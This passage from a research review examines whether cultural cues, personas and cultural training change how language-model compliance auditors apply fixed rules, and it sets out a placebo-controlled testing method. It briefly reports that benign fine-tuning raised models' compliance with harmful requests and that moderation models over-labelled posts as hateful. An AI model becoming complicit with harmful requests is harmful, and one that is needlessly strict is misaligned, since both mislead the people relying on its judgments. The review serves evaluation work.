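|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 54.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.0 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
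| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 86.9 |

With both cues, the models scored about 3 to 7 percentage points below their results on the original questions. Some of these losses change when measured against the neutral version, which adds only the sentence about the ID. Llama lost 6.7 points with both cues, but it lost 4 with the neutral sentence alone, so the cultural cues account for 2.7. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the neutral sentence than without it, so its loss grows from 5.8 points to 7.1.

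A single cue had very little effect. When only the identity or only the context changed, every model except MedGemma 27B scored within a point of its neutral result, and one question is worth 0.7 points. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for every kind of cue, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 139 of the original questions correctly and between 138 and 142 with each of the three identities. Only the combined cues provide fairly convincing evidence of an effect.

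Even there, the control is incomplete because the neutral version adds one sentence, while the combined version changes the question in two places. Part of the loss may therefore come from the amount of irrelevant detail. A better control would describe a patient from Ohio who is a keen cyclist and whose symptoms began at the cycling club. If GPT-5.2 also lost four points on that version, the problem would be distraction, and removing every mention of religion would not fix it.

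Asking the models to explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before answering reduced the combined loss to less than 1 point for MedGemma 27B and less than 3 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before answering, still lost about 5 points. Explanations that mentioned the patient's culture led to a wrong answer more than half the time. This suggests that the models sometimes reasoned from a stereotype, though they may also have mentioned culture when they were already unsure.

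An AI auditor that reads each employee's name and religion faces a similar risk, whether or not it has been adapted to local values. But personal details do not always affect the verdict, as the test with sympathetic parties in *Silicon Formalism* showed.

### Giving the judge an identity

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an adapted auditor in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, because their cues described the judge, although the identities were political rather than cultural. They had six open models answer a 62-item political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 invented characters. For each model, they then picked 400 characters whose answers were extreme and had the model label the same posts as hateful or not in each of those roles.

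Assigning roles barely changed overall accuracy. On 10,000 written statements, accuracy averaged over all the roles was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with no role. The researchers describe the changes as negligible, which overlooks a 6.5-point loss by one small model that judged memes. But the roles did change how strictly statements were judged, which a company that monitored only accuracy would have missed. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 31.5% of the statements as hate speech in authoritarian right-wing roles and 36.7% in libertarian left-wing ones.

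In a second test, the models judged 688 posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the percentage that each of two models classified as hateful.

| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left-wing roles | Llama 8B, right-wing roles | Llama 70B, left-wing roles | Llama 70B, right-wing roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
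| Communists | 65.0 | 43.0 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

The small Llama showed a simple threshold shift, in which left-wing roles were stricter about every target. With the large Llama, left-wing roles caught more of the attacks on liberals, and right-wing roles caught more of the attacks on Republicans. This partisan pattern resembles the pattern noise among human judges, and Qwen2.5 32B showed it too. Greater capability may therefore make a model better at playing a biased judge, though this reading is tentative because it rests on three text models from two families.

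The study had no placebo persona with an irrelevant trait, such as a judge who lives at number 14, which weakens any comparison between a persona and no persona. The comparison between left and right personas still holds, because both sides were assigned a persona and the results average over many characters.

Religion and race are closer to what governments mean by culture. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models single-attribute identities, such as "Muslim", and asked them to classify 500 posts as normal, offensive or hateful. The cue again described the judge. Personas of different religions agreed well in GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Medium, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.86 and 0.83, but the alpha was only 0.63 in Qwen3 32B.

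Religion may not explain that disagreement, because Qwen3's personas agreed even less, at 0.54, when they differed only in how lonely they were. Loneliness has no obvious bearing on whether a post is hateful, so it serves as an accidental placebo cue. Some of the disagreement is probably also random variation, since the models ran at their default settings. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that personality types changed hate-speech labels too. Political views are a better candidate for a real effect, because agreement was lowest or joint lowest for them in all three models. In Mistral, it fell to 0.57 for political views but stayed at or above 0.83 for every other attribute.

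A larger problem was that all three models exaggerated the severity of posts, about as much with a persona as without one. GPT-OSS labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech under nearly every identity. A company that compared only the adapted versions of such an auditor would find them consistent and might not notice that every version was too strict.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on national cultures. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or no persona. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the same images. Annotators mostly agreed within each group, but the two groups' average ratings were slightly negatively correlated. For instance, many Americans associate ready-made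 food from a convenience store with low quality, while many Chinese people associate it with a fresh, reliable meal.

The personas moved the ratings in the expected direction, but not very far. American annotators gave 213 of the images an average score of 2 or less. The models scored these images that low 10% to 24% of the time without a persona, and 22% to 27% of the time with the most effective American persona. On Chinese images, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese annotators even with an American persona, partly because the models rarely gave low scores and the Chinese annotators gave higher scores than the American annotators on the disputed images. Most of the personas' effect came from the cultural label. Describing the persona at greater length or translating the prompt into Chinese added almost nothing.

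Like version B, the ban on "lavish" gifts, these ratings have no correct answer, so a shift between personas is not in itself a mistake. But a company that wants local standards may not get them from a persona. Its "American" auditor could apply a standard that matches neither the original model's nor that of actual Americans. The human benchmark is rather limited, though, with only five annotators on each side.

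Tasks with fixed answers are a better match for version A. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) assigned identities to models performing tasks such as managing databases and playing a card game. DeepSeek V3's accuracy in the card game fell from 71.2% to 48.5% when it was given a Christian identity, and Qwen3's fell from 61.7% to 37.9% when it was given a white identity. These losses are much larger than those in the medical study, and religion and race are irrelevant to the game. But other identities improved performance on other tasks, and there is no obvious reason why a Christian identity would lower accuracy in a card game.

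*Persona Non Grata* (2026) points to instability as the explanation. The correct answers to its multiple-choice questions are the same for everyone, yet changing the persona changed which questions a model got right, even when the personas were closely related. There is therefore fairly good evidence that giving a judge an identity can affect its answers on unrelated tasks, but only weak evidence that the effect depends on the culture in question. Developers should care about this difference, even if an applicant who gets the wrong label may not, because writing a more accurate description of Kazakh values will not help if any description would have the same effect.

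### When the account of local custom is wrong

A developer can also adapt an auditor by telling it what people in a place do, and the developer will sometimes be wrong. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false descriptions of local customs. They used the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on social customs, to build 9,261 everyday situations set in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host. According to the Atlas, Indonesians do not open gifts immediately. In the false version, the researchers told the model that Indonesians do.

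The cue described the setting of the case and the customs there, not the judge. When Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B were given only the country, they chose the documented behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time. After a false statement about the custom, this fell to between 29% and 44%, which is worse than guessing. Results were similar for written advice. Most answers that departed from the documented custom followed the false one, and few expressed doubt.

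The models still contained the relevant knowledge when they answered incorrectly. Arif and colleagues blocked the connections through which a model draws on the false statement while it writes. Among the situations each model had got right from the country alone, this raised the share of correct answers from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. Teaching the models more about each country would therefore not solve the problem, because they already had the knowledge but relied on the false statement instead.

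The source of the claim mattered enormously. The table shows how often the models' written advice still followed the documented custom.

| How the prompt presented the false custom | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| With no source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| With the user expressing doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

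If an auditor applying version C retrieves a business handbook that wrongly describes 200-dollar hampers as customary in some city, this evidence suggests it will probably accept the handbook and clear the hampers. If another office's system retrieves a different handbook, the same gift in the same city gets a different label. The courts in the cosmetics and obscenity cases treated local custom as something to find out, but these models accepted an unsupported sentence as proof of it, and adding a citation made them even more likely to do so.

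The experiment did not include a closed rule, so it does not show whether a stated custom would override one. An auditor under version A should ignore the handbook even if it is accurate. A model that defers to whatever its prompt states might follow either the handbook or the 50-dollar limit, since both are in the prompt, and it is hard to predict which.

All three models are fairly small, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may resist more often. They also treat the Cultural Atlas as correct, but customs vary within a country, so a person who contradicts it may be describing their own community accurately.

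Further training on correct answers about each country improved the models' advice when the prompt gave only the country, but it lowered the share of false customs they resisted to between 4% and 15%. Adding examples in which the right response was to correct a false claim raised that share to between 85% and 92%, and it was just as high for countries that were not in the training data. But the models then followed true customs 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any further training.

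### Side effects of cultural training

In that experiment, a developer teaching a model local customs would also have changed how it handles conflicting text. Other researchers have tested whether cultural training affects general knowledge and reasoning, with mixed results. Two early projects, *CultureLLM* (2024) and *CulturePark* (2024), fine-tuned models on cultural data and reported that their scores on a set of 21 reasoning and language tasks mostly held steady or improved.

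Later work is less reassuring. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) adapted models to one culture at a time with data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The models' scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, changed by amounts that depended on the language and the data. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards a country's values by altering their internal activity as they ran, without changing their weights. On 1,000 exam questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.4%, while Llama's changed little. Some of those questions were culturally sensitive, so part of the drop may be on topics where culture is relevant.

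None of these scores counts flips, which can cancel out, so the early reports of no harm leave open how many individual answers moved.

For an auditor, a change in strictness may matter more than a loss of knowledge. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B more careful about cultural taboos. The model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.0% after it was trained only on questions that contained cultural traps. It had begun to react to sensitive words and ignore context. An auditor with the same training might flag any gift record that mentions alcohol or a religious festival, whatever the gift cost.

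Such a shift can happen even when nobody tries to teach values. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on harmless material in various languages and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more for a model trained and tested in another language than for one trained and tested in English. Some models, mainly from the Qwen family, instead refused more after training, and this effect was also often larger in other languages. Harmless training of this kind is roughly a placebo for cultural training, so if developers tune one auditor on Estonian text and another on English text, and the Estonian one turns out stricter, Estonian values need not be the reason.

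Changes can also affect people the developer did not have in mind. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to improve two models' survey answers for the five groups they represented worst. The training had no statistically significant side effects on average across the other 58 groups, but this average concealed effects in opposite directions for different countries. In Bielik, a Polish model, the five worst-represented groups were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese after it. The study measured how well the models matched survey answers, and it is unknown whether labels under a rule would shift in the same way. Still, the result suggests that a company adapting a shared auditor for its Kazakh office should recheck the labels in its other offices.

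One way to limit such spillovers is to keep each culture's training separate. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added eight small trainable modules to a frozen model, along with a router that selects two of them based on the question and the user's demographic profile, which serves as the cultural cue. Different demographic groups shared 18.2% of their modules on questions about values and 76.4% on mathematics problems. The router had apparently learned, without explicit instruction, to rely less on the user's profile for mathematics.

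That is encouraging for closed rules, although nearly a quarter of the modules still differed on problems with one correct answer. The overlap also measures only which modules the model uses, not whether its answers match. Groups that share both modules could still get different results because their profiles appear in the prompt, and groups with different modules could get the same result. To find out whether version A is safe from this kind of adaptation, someone would have to give the system the same gift record under many profiles and count how often it assigns each label.

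## Can a cultural cue make a model apply the wrong body of rules?

An auditor's label can also change because the model swapped one rule for another. Suppose a company limits unreported gifts to 50 dollars, as in version A, and the auditor's instructions mention a country whose civil-service code allows gifts of up to 100. The model may read the record of the 80-dollar gift correctly, compare it with 100 and answer "compliant". In that case it has applied the wrong rule strictly, whereas some models in the earlier experiments became more lenient while the rule stayed fixed.

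Framework selection is the model's choice of which body of rules to apply when more than one could govern. A model that chooses the right rules can still give the wrong label if it recalls them incorrectly. For example, one model might choose the company's code but incorrectly recall its limit as 100 dollars, while another chooses the civil-service code and quotes it accurately, and both will clear the gift. Giving the model the text of the company's code would correct the recall error, but it might not correct the choice of the wrong code.

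### A late payment under two sets of rules

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in Islamic finance, which prohibits interest and has its own detailed standards, written by a body called AAOIFI. Many ordinary financial questions therefore have different correct answers under those standards and under Western rules.

Suppose a borrower pays a 1,000-dollar instalment three months late, and the contract rate is 12% a year. The correct answers below follow the study's example of a late payment, but the figures and the incorrect answers are invented.

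| | Islamic standards | Western rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The borrower pays a penalty to charity, and the debt stays at 1,000 dollars | The lender charges a late fee and about 30 dollars in interest |
| Incorrect | The lender keeps the penalty as compensation for the delay | The lender doubles the interest rate, although the contract never mentioned this |

The researchers wrote 304 questions, each with four answers of this kind. They started with an Arabic collection of Islamic-finance questions that experts had checked, and removed every term that would reveal a framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the Western answers from regulatory texts and also drafted the incorrect answers, and experts reviewed both. Each incorrect answer contained two or three real errors but kept the standard numbers and professional tone of the correct one. The researchers dropped 78 candidate questions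 because the two frameworks led to the same economic result in different words.

Twelve models then answered the questions in English and Arabic under 50 conditions, including one with no cue and one with a placebo. In the others, a sentence or two before the question described the person asking. The table shows how some of these cues changed the average share of Islamic answers, whether right or wrong, across the twelve models in English.

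| What the user mentioned | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wanting a Shariah-compliant option | +66 |
| Working at an Islamic bank | +62 |
| Being a Muslim | +49 |
| Having just paid zakat, a religious contribution | +30 |
| Living in a Gulf city such as Riyadh | +24 |
| Living in a city such as Tehran | +22 |
| A man's name such as Abdulrahman | +13 |
| An Arab Christian man's name such as Boutros | +5 |
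| Placebo | 0 |
| A Western man's name such as David | −2 |
| Following no religion | −11 |

A request for a Shariah-compliant option is an instruction, and a model should follow it. Weaker cues, such as names, are more worrying for an auditor. Customers called Abdulrahman received Islamic answers about 15 percentage points more often than customers called David, although a name doesn't determine which rules govern a loan. A public lender that applied different rules to these customers because of their names would struggle to identify a relevant difference between them.

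The cities are more ambiguous cues, since an address can affect which law applies. But the models reacted about equally to Tehran and Riyadh, even though Iran allows only Islamic banking and Saudi Arabia also licenses conventional banks. They seem to have treated the city as a hint about the customer rather than information about the law. Some cues had the opposite of the expected effect. "I am a Christian" made the two models that the researchers class as large and open-weight choose Islamic answers 22 points more often, perhaps because they reacted to any mention of religion. The three frontier models, the most capable in the study, chose them 14 points less often.

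### The right framework with the wrong rule

The next table shows the results when the user asked for a Shariah-compliant option. The error rates cover only the answers that used the Islamic framework.

| Model | Islamic answers, no cue | Islamic answers, with request | Share of these that were wrong, no cue | Share of these that were wrong, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 99% | 10% | 8% |
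| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 99% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 96% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 97% | 36% | 66% |

Gemma and Qwen, the two large open-weight models, almost always switched to the Islamic framework but got 57% to 66% of their answers within it wrong. The frontier models switched just as readily without a comparable loss of accuracy, and Opus became slightly more accurate. The other seven models were smaller and got 57% to 79% of their Islamic answers wrong. The three of these built mainly for Arabic did little better than the rest. This may discourage governments that commission a national model, because a model can favour local rules without knowing them well.

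After the request, Qwen chose an Islamic answer to all 48 questions about securities, but 35 of those answers were incorrect and only 13 were correct. With no cue, it had answered 41 of the 48 correctly under one framework or the other. A test that offered only one Islamic and one Western answer to each question would have missed this problem and given Qwen a perfect score for respecting the customer's wishes.

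The request probably led Qwen and Gemma to apply Islamic finance rules they had never learned properly, so their errors don't necessarily show that it made them worse at Islamic finance. With no cue, Gemma chose an Islamic answer on only about 12 of the 304 questions, and those may have been the ones it knew best. The researchers also asked 41 questions about purely Islamic institutions, such as charitable endowments, for which there was no Western answer to switch from. The two large open-weight models still got 58% of their Islamic answers wrong. Elbadry and colleagues examined the internal calculations of eight open models and found some evidence against this explanation in six of them, where the correct Islamic answer was ahead at an early stage before an incorrect one overtook it. Their method only describes what happens in the calculation, so it is hard to say whether those models had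 the knowledge.

The error rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Qwen did worse than random guessing between the two Islamic answers, which would be wrong half the time. This is less surprising because the researchers designed the incorrect answers to attract a model that relies on vocabulary. Some models also strongly preferred certain answer positions, and each question appeared in only one order. The two models described as large have only 14 and 27 billion parameters. The contrast with the frontier models is big enough to hold despite these limitations, but a company's own auditor may not have the same 66% error rate.

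### The language of the question

Frontier models could apply the rules of both frameworks, but which one they applied was not stable. With no cue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Islamic answers to 28% of the questions in English and 82% of the same questions in Arabic. Its error rate within the Islamic framework was 8% in both languages. Someone who checked only whether its answers were valid under some set of rules would have missed the difference between languages.

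*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) found a similar effect for national law. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's system each assumed.

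When the researchers added no instructions, many answers were general or compared several countries. But when they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Most of the other answers to Chinese prompts were general. All seven models showed the same tendency. Even the Chinese models assumed American rules for 81% of the English prompts under this instruction, compared with 70% for the American models.

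An auditor works under similar pressure. It usually has to choose a label and can't reply that the answer depends on the country. If a developer forgets to specify the governing law, the auditor will probably assume one, and an office that receives applications in two languages might apply a different law to each language.

Wang and Suresh acknowledge that their result is an association. The Chinese prompts differ from the English ones in wording as well as language, and the companies that run some of the models may add hidden instructions about location. A bare phrase is much vaguer than a real application, which would normally contain an address, a currency or the name of an agency. Without such details, guessing the country from the language isn't unreasonable. But the guess is wrong for people such as a Chinese speaker living in Germany, who may have no way to spot the error.

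### Wrong rules without a cultural cue

Models can also confuse jurisdictions even when the question names the right one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two recent models for income limits in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own limits, as a percentage of the federal poverty level. The 153 questions covered three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice.

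With no mention of culture, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current value both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. These questions covered closed rules with a single correct number. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% limit for infants as New Mexico's.

A wrong number that matches another state's limit may not have come from that state. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so some matches will be coincidences. Others are old limits from the state itself. Claude's figure of 41% for parents in Oklahoma is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng excluded such cases. Counting every match would have raised the totals to 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude, while a stricter check lowered them to 15 and 8. A company that finds its Kazakh auditor quoting another country's limit should therefore check old versions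 of the Kazakh rule before blaming the adaptation.

Strong models can be bad at choosing between an old and a new version of a law, which is a kind of framework selection. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions applied. China replaced several older statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes about earlier events. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the old law. Most of their errors came from applying the Code to cases it did not govern.

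The models mostly had the knowledge they needed to choose the right version of the law. When asked directly, they identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and they answered most questions about when each version applies. A short reminder to consider the timing of events, which did not reveal the answer, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to 11%. These models chose the wrong version of rules they knew, while the smaller models in the Islamic-finance study chose the framework the customer wanted but got its rules wrong. The good results of frontier models in Islamic finance therefore do not show that they select frameworks well in general.

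### When the prompt contains the rule

In the experiments so far, the models had to rely on memory or pick from ready-made answers. An auditor usually has the governing rule in its prompt, which should make substitution much rarer because the model doesn't have to decide which body of rules to consult or recall what the rule says.

Some evidence suggests that just naming the legal system helps a lot. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked models how Chinese, Californian and German law would treat neutrally described events. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, a guardian may have to ratify the contract in China, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. GPT-5.6 was right 99.6% of the time when the question named one legal system. When it had to match several conclusions to the three systems, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time, compared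 with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. When GPT-5.6 failed, it usually got all three systems wrong, so the answer format may have contributed. An auditor's task is closer to the version with one named system.

The closest test in which the model was given the legal texts is an experiment on choosing between two states' laws, which *Silicon Formalism* repeated with GPT-5. A driver had injured his passenger, and her losses for pain and similar harm came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not. The prompt contained the facts, both sides' arguments and the full legal sources. In half the cases the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, here meant to be the state where both people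 lived.

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. The human judges chose it 52% of the time, partly because they tended to avoid the cap. However, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

Older models were less reliable. GPT-4.1 always followed the expected law in South Dakota but never in Wyoming, even though its prompt included Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule. Supplying a rule therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it, although the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that this problem is becoming less common.

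The irrelevant detail in that experiment was sympathy for one of the parties. Nobody appears to have tested a model by giving it the governing rule along with a cultural cue that points to a different rule. The results for GPT-5 are some reason for optimism about a closed rule such as version A, whose text leaves little for another framework to fill in. They are less reassuring about version B, because a mention of Riyadh or Ramadan could affect which standard of "lavish" the model adopts.

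The prompt can also contain the wrong rule. *When Context Misleads* (2026) deals with prompts that demonstrate a rule with no authority over the case, for example because it is private or hypothetical. It proposes training models on examples in which only a plain-language description reveals whether the rule applies. An auditor that searches for its own rules can retrieve one that doesn't apply by accident. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) studied a system that answers questions about AI policy and found that it occasionally retrieved passages from the wrong country, because governments reuse each other's wording. The model could then attribute the passage to the country in the question.

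Cultural adaptation could make such mistakes more common, though this is a guess. If an auditor's instructions say that it assists officers in Kazakhstan, its search query may include "Kazakhstan", and the system may retrieve a Kazakh code for a gift that only the company's own code governs. The model could then apply that code without error, so a reviewer would find the mistake only by checking which document the system had retrieved.

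## How can one test whether an adapted auditor applies the same rule consistently?

A company with Estonian, Emirati and Kazakh versions of its gift auditor could run the missing experiment itself. Researchers in medicine, content moderation and AI safety have developed most of the components. The test needs a few hundred records, a few days of lawyers' time and several thousand model calls.

### Records and right answers

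The company should use real records where it can and include plenty of borderline ones. Weng and colleagues made half of their main sample ambiguous, although only about a tenth of the source material was. Oversampling ambiguous records makes effects easier to find but exaggerates how often they occur. If verdicts flip on 20% of borderline records and 2% of clear ones, the flip rate is 11% in a half-and-half sample but 3.8% in a normal caseload with one borderline record in ten. It is safer to report the rates for borderline and clear records separately.

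Two or three lawyers then separately compare every record with every rule before anyone runs the model. They write down the right label and, following the relevance test, whether any local fact or value could change it. Under version A, which sets a limit of 50 dollars, no local fact or value can change the label. Under version C, which exempts customary local hospitality, the lawyers also name the custom that matters. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri relied on one clinician for the equivalent step. Using more than one reader is better because if a lawyer overlooks a local exception, a correct change of label will look like an error.

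### Running each record several ways

The model, the rule and the record stay the same throughout, and only the instructions change:

| Condition | Example of the instructions |
|---|---|
| No cue | "You assist compliance officers." |
| Placebo cue | "You assist compliance officers in Building 14." |
| Country | "You assist compliance officers in Kazakhstan." |
| Description of values | A paragraph on what festival gifts mean to business partners in Kazakhstan |
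| Longer placebo | A paragraph of the same length on the office heating system |

If the company retrained the model instead of changing its instructions, the placebo is a second copy that the company trained for the same length of time on neutral text in the same language.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows how a test without a placebo can mislead. Researchers placed French–English vocabulary notes before English test questions, and a small model's scores seemed to rise by 5 to 9 percentage points on three tasks. The gain shrank to 2.3 points when they fixed an unrelated difference in the prompts. Random, irrelevant notes produced a gain of 2.6 points, so the vocabulary had contributed nothing. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), some placebo details changed GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings more than demographic details did, although the changes from demographic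 details were more systematic.

A consistency test needs more than one prompt wording per culture, because a result that appears under only one wording is probably due to that wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts nine common ways of giving a model an identity, from "You are a..." to an imitation interview. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) addressed wording effects by rerunning all 23 of its models with a second, structurally different template.

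The company should also run each prompt several times. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used up to twenty runs for survey questions and three for longer situations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited runs could remove only two-thirds of the variance in that example, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, since that changes the behaviour under study. If the auditor will run at temperature 1, the company should test it at temperature 1. If the auditor will read each claim only once, the company should report the flip rate for single runs as well as for averages, because employees will get the result of a single run.

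The auditor should state which rule and limit it applied, and the system should log any document it retrieved, so that a reviewer can tell whether the auditor read the company's code leniently or correctly applied somebody else's. The company also has to decide in advance how to count answers that its software cannot read. Weng and colleagues found an excess flip rate of 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash when they ignored such answers and 26.6% when they counted them as flips.

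### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A company tests 200 records under version A and runs each one four times: without a cue, with a placebo cue, with a cue for culture A, and with a cue for culture B. It counts a flip whenever a record's label differs from the one it got without a cue.

| Cue | Flips | Flip rate | Excess over placebo | 95% interval, treating the conditions as independent |
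|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 12 | 6% | | |
| Culture A | 18 | 9% | 3 points | −2 to 8 |
| Culture B | 30 | 15% | 9 points | 3 to 15 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in samples of size *n*:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Only culture B shows a clear effect. Culture A's interval includes zero, so its extra six flips could easily be due to chance. The interval also includes 8 points, so the company cannot conclude that culture A is harmless.

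The placebo condition already contains jitter, because its labels come from a fresh run. Suppose that rerunning the unchanged prompt would flip 8 of the 200 labels, or 4%. Then roughly 8 of the 12 placebo flips and 8 of culture B's 30 would have happened anyway. Subtracting the placebo rate already removes these flips, so subtracting jitter as well would remove them twice. The excess flip rate, which subtracts jitter alone, would be 11 points for culture B, but any added phrase would have caused 2 of those points. Jitter is still worth measuring separately, because only jitter shrinks with repeated runs.

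Treating the conditions as independent wastes information, because they all use the same 200 records. A record near the boundary may flip whatever the company adds to the instructions. And if the run without a cue happened to give a record an unusual label, that record will seem to flip in every other condition. Suppose 8 records flip with both the placebo and culture B:

| | Flips with culture B | Does not flip with culture B |
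|---|---|---|
| Flips with placebo | 8 | 4 |
| Does not flip with placebo | 22 | 166 |

The 8 records in the top left and the 166 in the bottom right reacted to both cues in the same way, so they cannot favour either. The evidence lies in the 22 that flipped only with culture B and the 4 that flipped only with the placebo. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes/no results, uses just those two numbers:

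*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (22 − 4) / √26 ≈ 3.5

A *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the two cues had the same flip rate. The paired 95% interval for culture B is about 4 to 14 points, somewhat narrower than before. If culture A also shares 8 flips with the placebo, its split is 10 to 4, *z* is 1.6, and its interval narrows to about −1 to 7. The verdict on culture A stays the same, but the company has a better idea of how bad the effect could be.

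The choice of McNemar test matters when few records change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The paper recommends the simple formula above or a variant called mid-*p*, which never exceeded its nominal 5% rate of false alarms in these scenarios.

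### Which way do the labels move?

Of culture B's 30 flips, 24 go from "violation" to "compliant" and 6 go the other way, a net fall of 18 violations. If the cue had only added random variation to the auditor's verdicts, one would expect about 15 flips each way. McNemar's formula gives *z* = 3.3 and a mid-*p* value of about 0.0009, so a split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. The culture B cue has made the auditor more lenient, which is a threshold shift.

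The company should also check the direction of the placebo flips, because an irrelevant detail can push verdicts one way. The version numbers and committee notes in Weng and colleagues' test made judges stricter, and in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) irrelevant labels moved most judges' verdicts towards one side. Suppose the 12 placebo flips are split evenly, with 6 in each direction. Subtracting them from culture B's flips leaves 18 excused violations and no new ones, so all the excess flips are towards leniency.

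Suppose a culture C also causes 30 flips, but 15 in each direction. If the auditor found 80 violations without a cue, it finds 62 with culture B and 80 with culture C. A manager who compares violation rates will notice the fall from 40% to 31% under culture B but see nothing wrong with culture C, although both cues changed the answer for 30 employees. Under a closed rule with two labels, every flip either creates an error or corrects one, so the manager can use the lawyers' labels to count how many correct answers became wrong. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri's design includes this measure, as a share of the originally correct answers.

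Repeated runs make it possible to separate leniency from scatter more exactly. For one record, let *q*₀ be the probability of "violation" with the placebo and *q*₁ the probability with the cultural cue. Take the chance that a run with one cue disagrees with a run with the other, and subtract the average jitter within the two conditions. What remains is

[*q*₁(1 − *q*₀) + *q*₀(1 − *q*₁)] − [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)] = (*q*₁ − *q*₀)²

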